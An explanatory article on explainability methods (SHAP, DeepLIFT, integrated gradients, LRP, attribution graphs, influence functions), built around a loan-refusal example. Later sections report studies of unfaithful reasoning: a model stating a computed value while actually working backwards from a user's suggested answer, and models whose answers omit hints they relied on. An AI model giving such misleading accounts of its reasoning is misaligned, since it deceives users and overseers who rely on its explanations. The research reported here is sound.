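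### Independent or correlated features

Suppose the lender has chosen its background population and wants the score for the coalition "high income". It has to fill in the other features somehow. It can draw them from the whole population, as if they had nothing to do with income:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*, *X*<sub>rest</sub>) ]

Or it can draw them only from people who also have a high income:

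*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*, *X*<sub>rest</sub>) | *X<sub>S</sub>* = *x<sub>S</sub>* ]

Researchers call these the interventional (or marginal) and the observational (or conditional) versions. They agree if the features are independent, and can differ a lot if they aren't.

Suppose a model receives income and home ownership but uses only income, giving 30 points for a high income and 0 for a lower one. Half the population has a high income, and exactly those people own homes. A homeowner with a high income scores 30, which is 15 above the average. The interventional version gives +15 to income and 0 to home ownership. In the observational version, either feature alone is enough to predict a score of 30, so each gets +7.5.

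An auditor who saw the second result might accuse the lender of favouring homeowners, although the model would give the same score to a tenant with the same income. The interventional version avoids this mistake by running the model on homeowners with lower incomes, who don't exist in this population. That is harmless with this model, but a complex model's outputs for such people may be close to arbitrary. Surrogates have the same problem with synthetic cases.

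*Rational Shapley Values* recommends the interventional version (which it calls marginal) for explaining the model itself, and the observational one when the question is about the wider system and impossible combinations would cause problems. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version, then assumed the features were independent to simplify the calculation. The most common software packages use the interventional version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). The interventional version seems the better default for the applicant's question about how the lender's model treated her.

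### Computing SHAP values quickly

Three features make eight coalitions, and thirty make more than a billion. For a linear model with independent features, we can skip the coalitions and calculate the contribution of feature *i* as its coefficient times its difference from the average, *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − E[*x<sub>i</sub>*]). If a model gives 2 points per $1,000 of income, somebody who earns $10,000 more than average gets +20 for income.

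For other black boxes, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which is LIME with different weights. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a linear model to the scores. A coalition of size *s* gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the fit to match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly. Among the rest, the smallest and largest coalitions count most. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature gets about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and every coalition included, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

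To compare the two methods on the lending model, we can fit LIME to the same eight coalitions. If *σ* is very small, only our applicant and the cases that differ from her by one switch affect the fit. The coefficients are then −10 for the missed payment, +30 for the high income and 0 for the short history, which are the effects of changing one feature at a time. Her income now has the largest coefficient. If *σ* is very large, all eight cases count equally, and the coefficients are −35, +15 and −10, the same as the Shapley values. They match because no three features interact at once in this model, but in general the two sets of values would differ. This fit also gives her a score of 37.5, like the additive model in the section on readable models, because it isn't required to match the model's score of 50 for her.

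We can compute exact Shapley values for tree models without listing the coalitions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced an algorithm, now called TreeSHAP, that goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all coalitions would end up in each leaf. Whether a coalition reaches a leaf depends only on the features along that leaf's path, so the algorithm can ignore the other features there. This works in the lending tree because we can divide each leaf's score among the features that decide whether a coalition reaches it.

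| Leaf | Coalitions that reach it | Missed payment | High income | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Include missed payment and high income | +25 | +25 | 0 |
| 20 | Include missed payment, exclude high income | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 80 | Exclude missed payment and short history | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| 60 | Include short history, exclude missed payment | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| Total | | −35 | +15 | −10 |

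For example, the first leaf adds 50 points once both features have switched. Each feature switches after the other in half of the orders, so each gets +25. Additivity lets us sum the columns and, for a forest, sum over its trees in the same way.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the worst-case running time as *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves and *D* the largest depth. The direct method takes *TLM*2<sup>*M*</sup> for *M* features. With 500 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, and 30 features, *TLD*² is roughly a million operations, while the direct method takes roughly 10<sup>15</sup>. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time further while keeping the results exact.

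Users of TreeSHAP still have to choose how to fill in absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes an interventional version, which uses a reference dataset, from a path-dependent one. When the path-dependent version reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It needs no reference dataset, but its results depend on how the trees happen to be arranged.

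### The dispute over misleading scores

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued that SHAP's definition is flawed, so even exact SHAP values can mislead people. In the July talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or anchors "a myth". The argument matters because so many people rely on SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025.

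Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

They explain the output for the case in the first row. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason for it because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 has the value 1. Feature 2 is irrelevant in their sense because it belongs to no sufficient reason.

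If all four cases are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 moves the average to 1, fixing feature 2 moves it to 1.25, and fixing both gives 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it is fixed first and −0.25 when it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP thus assigns all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the output. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a model with no sudden jumps in its output that has the same problem, so the problem isn't limited to small tables.

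They blame the decision to score coalitions by average outputs, not Shapley's formula itself. Their replacement gives a coalition 1 if its feature values are enough to determine the output and 0 if they aren't. In the example, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the lender's refusal, the missed payment gets 1 and the other two features get 0. Other researchers have also taken the criticism seriously. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, offers its own family of measures meant to avoid SHAP's drawbacks.

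The replacement loses information that the applicant might want. A coalition determines her score of 50 only if it includes both the missed payment and the high income, so each gets 1/2 and credit history gets 0. The 0 for credit history agrees with her decision path, while SHAP's −10 does not. But the missed payment and the high income get the same value even though the first lowered her score and the second raised it, and the values no longer add up to the 30 points she wants explained.

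These scores are also hard to compute for complex models, so the tool nuSHAP estimates them by sampling coalitions. When it can't check a coalition against every possible input, it checks a sample, so a coalition it counts as sufficient might fail on an input outside the sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.70 on another dataset, and close to zero only on some of the larger ones, including images of handwritten digits, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two rankings is overstated. The iris data has only four features, so some of its overlap is due to chance. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two tools are designed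 to measure different things.

The best defence of SHAP rests on that difference. *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats attributions as contrastive explanations of why an output differs from the outputs of some reference cases, whereas a sufficient reason explains what keeps the output unchanged. Feature 2 can contribute nothing to keeping the output at 1 and still account for much of the gap between that output and another case's.

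*The Explanation Game* also notes that a feature can have opposite signs against different references, which explains the zero in the example. Feature 1 contributes +0.5 against the case where both features are 0, −0.5 against the case where only feature 2 is 1, and nothing against the other two cases, where feature 1 has the same value as in the input being explained. Feature 1 therefore affects two of the comparisons, but its contributions cancel when averaged. The average output of 0.75 is also a strange reference here, because the model never outputs that value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this as a general objection to asking why an output differs from the average.

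Naming a single reference doesn't remove the disagreement, however. If the reference is the case where both features are 0, feature 1 gets +0.5 and feature 2 gets +1, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. The defence shows that SHAP correctly computes what it is defined to compute, but not that people interpret the scores that way. Lundberg and Lee encouraged the other reading by describing SHAP as giving each feature an "importance value".

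For our applicant, much of the conflict disappears if the lender explains the decision instead of the score. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and we compare her with the reference applicant again, all four coalitions with the missed payment are refusals and the other four are approvals. The missed payment therefore gets −1, and her income and credit history get 0, so SHAP picks out the same feature as the sufficient reason. The −10 for credit history helped explain why she scored 30 points less than the reference applicant, but a person who has just been refused a loan probably doesn't want to know that.

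## Tracing an output back through a neural network

LIME and SHAP only need to run a model on altered cases. A developer who can see inside a neural network can instead start from one output and work backwards through the layers to the inputs. This is much faster when there are many features. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which is far too many to average over every order, as Shapley values require. One backward pass gives every pixel a number.

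A neural network consists of neurons, units that multiply each of their inputs by a weight and add up the results and a constant. Most then apply another function to this total, *z*. A common one is max(0, *z*), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. This function is flat for negative totals, which causes much of the difficulty in tracing an output back through the network.

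### When the gradient is zero

The gradient for a feature is how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradients are the coefficients. Training algorithms already calculate gradients, so it is natural to use them as explanations.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has a guarantor. Let *a* be 1 for homeowners and *b* be 1 for people with a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden neuron can apply this rule:

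*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*)

A *y* of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. For an applicant with both a home (*a* = 1) and a guarantor (*b* = 1), the neuron's total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it outputs 0 and *y* is 1. If *a* drops to 0.99, the total becomes −0.99 and the neuron still outputs 0. Lowering *b* slightly has the same result, so both gradients are zero, even though the lender would refuse somebody with neither a home nor a guarantor. Removing one feature completely doesn't reveal its importance either, because the other is enough for approval.

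*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* calls this problem saturation and uses a network with the same behavior to motivate its method, DeepLIFT.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT looks at the whole change from a reference input to the case, so a flat spot at the end doesn't hide it. The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a reference input, run the network on it, and record what every neuron outputs.
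2. Run the network on the case and record how far each neuron's output differs from its reference value.
3. Give each neuron a multiplier, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its total. For a plain weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight.
4. Multiply the weights and multipliers along every route from a feature to the output, and add up the routes. The feature's contribution is this number times the feature's own difference from the reference.

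The applicant with both a home and a guarantor can be compared with a reference applicant who has neither, (0, 0). From the reference to the applicant, the neuron's total falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and its output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is (−1) / (−2) = 0.5. Each feature enters the neuron with a weight of −1, and the neuron enters the network's output with a weight of −1, so the overall multiplier for each feature is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The home and the guarantor each get 0.5, and together they account for the rise in the network's output from 0 to 1.

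If the reference is instead (1, 0), somebody with a home but no guarantor, the neuron's total goes from 0 to −1. It outputs 0 both times, so its multiplier is 0 and both features get 0, even though the two people differ in whether they have a guarantor. This is correct because the lender would approve both of them, so there is no difference in output to explain.

The DeepLIFT paper recommends choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. It uses a blank background for images of handwritten digits. For DNA, it uses either the typical frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

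The basic version, called the Rescale rule, can mislead when some inputs raise a neuron's total and others lower it. If a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, this rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, although both matter. The paper's alternative, RevealCancel, groups the increases and decreases separately and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, it splits the credit evenly between them, as Shapley values do.

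### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a different repair. They keep the gradient but average it along the straight line from the reference input *x′* to the case *x*. The contribution of feature *i* is

(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x<sub>i</sub>* ] d*α*

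where *F* is the network's output and *α* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In practice, software calculates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

For the applicant with a home and a guarantor, the line from (0, 0) passes through points such as (0.3, 0.3). Both gradients are 1 until *α* reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so each averages 0.5 along the line and each feature gets 0.5. Along the line from (1, 0), both gradients are 0 throughout, so both features get 0. DeepLIFT gives the same contributions. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two outputs.

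The methods can disagree on other networks. Take these two formulas:

- max(0, *a* − 1 − *b*)
- max(0, max(0, *a* − 1) − *b*)

The formulas max(0, *a* − 1 − *b*) and max(0, max(0, *a* − 1) − *b*) give the same output whenever *a* and *b* aren't negative. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, both output 1. Using (0, 0) as the reference input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes +1.5 to *a* and −0.5 to *b* for the first formula, but +2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients attributes +1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this difference a flaw in DeepLIFT, because chance events in training may determine which of two equivalent networks a developer gets.

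Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four replacement sets of axioms. But a uniqueness proof only helps someone who accepts the axioms. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

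### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output itself instead of a difference from a reference. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In the version that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes, relevance passes unchanged through functions like max(0, *z*), and each neuron then shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its total:

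*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>ij</sub>* / *z<sub>j</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the output of neuron *i*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight from *i* to *j*, *z<sub>j</sub>* is neuron *j*'s total, and *R* is relevance. Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

According to the DeepLIFT paper, the original LRP rules are equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to multiplying each input by its gradient, so they don't fix saturation. In the home-or-guarantor network, both features get 0 and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the formula. The basic rule doesn't avoid the zero-gradient problem here, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as avoiding it.

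Researchers still use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in newer tools. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include it in a method for identifying which concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers.

### The lending model as a network

A network with two hidden neurons can reproduce the lending model from the earlier sections. Let *m* be 1 for a missed payment, *h* be 1 for a high income and *s* be 1 for a short credit history.

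score = 80 − 60*m* + 30 max(0, *m* + *h* − 1) − 20 max(0, *s* − 2*m*)

The first neuron is active only for people with both a missed payment and a high income, and it adds 30 points back to their score. The second is active only for people with a short history and no missed payment. Our applicant has *m*, *h* and *s* all equal to 1, so the first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and she scores 80 − 60 + 30 = 50. The reference applicant has all three equal to 0 and scores 80.

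| Method | Missed payment | High income | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or basic LRP | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | −45 | +15 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −45 | +15 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | −35 | +15 | −10 |
| Shapley values | −35 | +15 | −10 |

The first row adds up to 0, so it doesn't account for the 30-point difference between the two applicants. It also doesn't give the effect of removing a feature. Without the missed payment, our applicant would score 60, a gain of 10 points rather than 30. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) deals with the same kind of gap in the networks behind language models.

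The other rows all add up to −30. DeepLIFT's inventors describe it as a fast approximation of Shapley values, and with RevealCancel it matches them exactly here, partly by luck. If training had produced max(0, 2*m* + *h* − 2) as the first neuron instead, the network would still score all eight possible applicants correctly, and the Shapley values would be the same. But integrated gradients and the Rescale rule would give −40 to the missed payment and +10 to the income, and RevealCancel would give −30, +10 and −10.

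The two networks differ only at in-between inputs, such as an applicant with three quarters of a missed payment. No such applicant exists, so the lender's records give no reason to prefer one network over the other. Yet the path that integrated gradients follows to the real applicant passes through these inputs, so her contributions depend on the network's behaviour there.

### Whether DeepLIFT makes a decision traceable

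IBM's description of DeepLIFT as an example of traceability is partly justified, because the method passes through every neuron and a developer can record how much of the change in the output went through each one. In the lending network, the first neuron accounts for +30 and the second for 0. But we can interpret those figures only because the formula is short enough to see what each neuron does. In a network with thousands of neurons, the developer gets a figure for each neuron but no description of what that neuron does.

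The contributions of the input features, which are what people normally look at, carry even less information about the steps. Imagine a stricter lender that approves only people who have both a home and a guarantor:

*y* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

For a lender that requires both features, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign 0.5 to each feature when an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither. They assign the same values for a lender that accepts either feature. If the applicant lost her guarantor, the second lender would still approve her and the first would refuse, but she could not tell from the contributions which lender she was dealing with.

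By design, integrated gradients always gives two networks with the same outputs the same contributions, however differently they calculate those outputs. This is reasonable for finding what an output depends on, but it means the method can't show how the network reached it. DeepLIFT's contributions do depend on the network's internal arrangement, but a reader can't tell from a contribution of +2 rather than +1.5 which arrangement produced it.

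So "traceability" is too strong a word for DeepLIFT. It divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs, which can help a developer notice, say, that a leaked feature dominates the result. It doesn't recover the rule the network applied or the steps it followed, as a decision path does for a tree. (Even the division needs checking, and a later section describes randomisation tests that do this for saliency maps, the image version of these scores.)

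### Attribution graphs in language models

To trace the steps that led to an output, a researcher has to know what the parts of the network represent. The most ambitious attempts have been on language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, whose neurons process the information at each position. The neurons are hard to label because each one often responds to several unrelated things.

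Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, get around this by replacing the MLP layers with something more readable:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers that has far more units but keeps nearly all of them inactive at any moment. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active per token. Anthropic calls these units "features", although they are internal parts of a model and not facts about a case.
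2. Label the units by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. For one prompt, hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The final output then matches exactly. The direct effect of one unit on another is now simply the first unit's activation times a weight.
4. Draw the units and their effects as an attribution graph, remove the parts with little influence on the output, and group units with similar roles by hand.
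5. Go back to the original model, suppress or boost a group of units, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute, which, like any surrogate, may not be faithful to the original.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

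The graph contained both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a longer route. On the longer route, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and units for the word "capital" activated units that promote naming a capital. The Texas units and the capital-naming units together promoted "Austin".

The interventions mostly confirmed this. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but barely affected the units for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the units for naming a capital were suppressed, the model produced something that wasn't a capital. Most convincingly, when the researchers turned off the Texas units and turned on California units found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". DeepLIFT could have scored how much "Dallas" and "capital" each contributed to the answer, but it couldn't have shown that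 the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone who needs an explanation of a particular output therefore probably won't get one from this method.

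A large part of each calculation also stays unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%, relative to the size of the signal it was meant to reproduce. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%, but the uncorrected substitute still chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. That test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence. The corrections make up the difference, but nobody can say what they represent. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was correction, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

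The method's other big gap is that it holds attention patterns fixed and doesn't explain them. Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this to units that respond to tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model settled on 1945. Later work has begun to fill this gap. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to units that reduced the model's attention to the correct option, and suppressing one of these units brought accuracy back to 93%.

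Finally, the interventions are a fairly coarse test because researchers usually suppress whole groups of units and check whether the output moves in the right direction. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how changes affected the corrected substitute and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer after the change but differed much more in later layers, so a graph with many steps is less trustworthy than one with few.

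### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a substitute with millions of units takes a lot of compute, and some of the 2026 follow-up work suggests it may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It scores each neuron with a backward pass that uses a rule from LRP.

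Arora and colleagues mainly tested grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when all but about 200 MLP neurons were set to their average values, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were. Ameisen and colleagues had found that their trained units worked better than neurons, but Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison only dropped weakly active neurons and didn't use this kind of scoring to select them.

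They also repeated the Dallas case. With the method, they found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer, and they picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups that match the ones from Claude, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but adjusting the "state" group didn't change it. Two different models and two different methods led to the same route, which is encouraging. But the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose which ones to keep while knowing what the earlier study had found.

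*ADAG* (2026), by the same researchers, automates the grouping and labelling, which should reduce the role of such choices. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that also takes images, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit.

Neurons may also be easier to label than people thought. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire. One neuron in an image model had puzzled people because it responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to snails. Using AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023, he managed to interpret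 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting individual neurons will give a complete picture, because a neuron with a clear meaning on its own can play a different part in combination with others.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. Researchers don't seem close to a complete record of how a large model reaches an answer.

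### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model reviewing loan applications might write that an applicant missed a payment, that this outweighs her income, and that the lender should therefore reject her. This text looks like a decision path and is far easier to read than an attribution graph.

A decision tree computes its output by following its decision path, whereas a language model's written reasoning is itself an output. The reasoning can affect the answer, since the model reads its own text, but it may leave out other things that affected the answer. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by changing the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning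 is broken, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it said it did. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of units estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from texts by people who do add that way.

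The other mismatch is more worrying. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. Each line follows from the one before, so a reader checking only the logic would miss the problem.

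*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures omissions like this on a larger scale. It tests 12 open-weight models that write a long "thinking" text before a shorter answer for the user. The models answered 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a user's opinion or a clue in the question's metadata. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of these, the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

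In those cases, anyone who saw only the answer would have got an explanation that left out a likely cause. But the figure may include cases where the model gave the hinted answer by coincidence, so there was no influence to report. A low rate doesn't prove that a model reports its use of hints either, because a model that mentions the hint in neither text doesn't count as diverging. The study only compares the two texts, so it can't show whether the thinking text is complete.

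*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation. It builds circuit graphs for individual sentences of the reasoning and compares them with what the sentences claim, so the method is limited by all the gaps in the graphs. A lender with a specific suspicion, such as that the model is copying a clerk's note saying "probably refuse", can use a simpler test. It can run the same application with and without the note and see whether the decision changes.

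Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. As models get better at this, the absence of a factor from their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that it didn't affect the answer.

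## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

The methods so far take the trained model as given. An applicant who suspects mistakes in the old loans used to train it wants to know how the output would change if the lender removed an example from the training data and retrained the model.

The lender can measure how a past loan affected a prediction by removing that loan from the training data and retraining the model. But it would have to retrain once for every example, which is impractical for a million loans and infeasible for a large language model. Most methods of training data attribution therefore try to estimate the effect using the model that has already been trained.

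### The influence function

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method estimates the effect of removing a training example by changing its weight very slightly and extrapolating. Deng, Hu and colleagues give the derivation in *A Survey of Data Attribution* (2025).

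Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts one example. If one example *z* gets an extra weight *ε*, training minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(*z<sub>i</sub>*, *θ*) + *ε* ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

With *ε* = 0 this is ordinary training, and with *ε* = −1/*n* the example drops out. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how fast the best parameters move as *ε* changes from zero:

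d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the approximate effect on the parameters of removing the example. Multiplying again by the gradient of the output *f* gives the effect on the output:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*θ*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

The last term, ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*), measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. An example that the model already predicts well has little pull. *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move. If the loss rises steeply, removing one example moves the parameters only slightly, because moving them further would raise the loss on the rest of the data. The same pull moves them much further if the loss is nearly flat. ∇*f* measures how much the output we want to explain depends on each parameter.

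### An example with ten borrowers

Suppose a lender has records of ten past borrowers, six of whom defaulted, and gives every new applicant the same predicted risk *θ*. It fits *θ* by least squares, with a loss of ½(*θ* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The best fit is the average, 0.60.

Removing one default leaves five defaults among nine borrowers, so the predicted risk falls from 0.60 to 0.556, a change of −0.044. The gradient of the removed loan's loss is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the output is also 1 because the output is *θ* itself. The influence estimate of the change is therefore (1/10) × (−0.40) = −0.040.

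| Loans removed | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One default | −0.044 | −0.040 |
| One repaid loan | +0.067 | +0.060 |
| Two defaults | −0.100 | −0.080 |
| All six defaults | −0.600 | −0.240 |

The estimate for one loan is slightly too small because it divides by ten when only nine loans remain. With thousands of loans, this difference would be negligible. The error for groups is more serious. Removing all six defaults would reduce the predicted risk to zero, but the six separate estimates add up to a fall of only 0.24.

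Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.50. Removing any one default leaves the risk at 0.556, so the applicant is still refused. Removing any two lowers it to 0.50, so the lender approves her. The defaults together cause her refusal, even though no single loan does.

### Other ways to estimate influence

The approach that takes the least computation is to search for training examples that resemble the input being explained. For text, a standard tool is BM25, a search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Other tools compare a model's internal representations of two texts. All of these tools assume that similar examples influenced the prediction, without estimating how it would change if an example were removed from the training data.

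TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead. Each time training uses an example *z*, the parameters take a small step. TracIn estimates how much each of those steps lowered the loss on the case we want to explain, *z′*, and adds up the results:

Σ<sub>t</sub> *η<sub>t</sub>* ∇ℓ(*z′*, *θ<sub>t</sub>*) · ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *η<sub>t</sub>* is the learning rate, which sets the size of step *t*. TracIn doesn't need the Hessian, but the developer must save copies of the model during training and calculate a gradient for every example at each copy. TracIn also ignores how later training changes the effect of each step.

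Unrolling methods estimate how the finished model would differ if training had skipped an example at one step. They start with the small difference this makes to the model at that step and carry it through every later step. Under the simplest training algorithm, each later step multiplies the difference by (*I* − *η<sub>t</sub>H<sub>t</sub>*), where *I* is the identity matrix. In the ten-borrower model with a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the difference by 10%, so 12% of it remains after 20 steps.

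Most developers now train with a more complicated algorithm, AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that failing to allow for AdamW is a major source of error in unrolling. They compared the estimates with the results of real retraining by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, allowing for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B at the highest learning rate, it raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.28. The errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that follow an example, so the estimates are least reliable for examples seen early in training.

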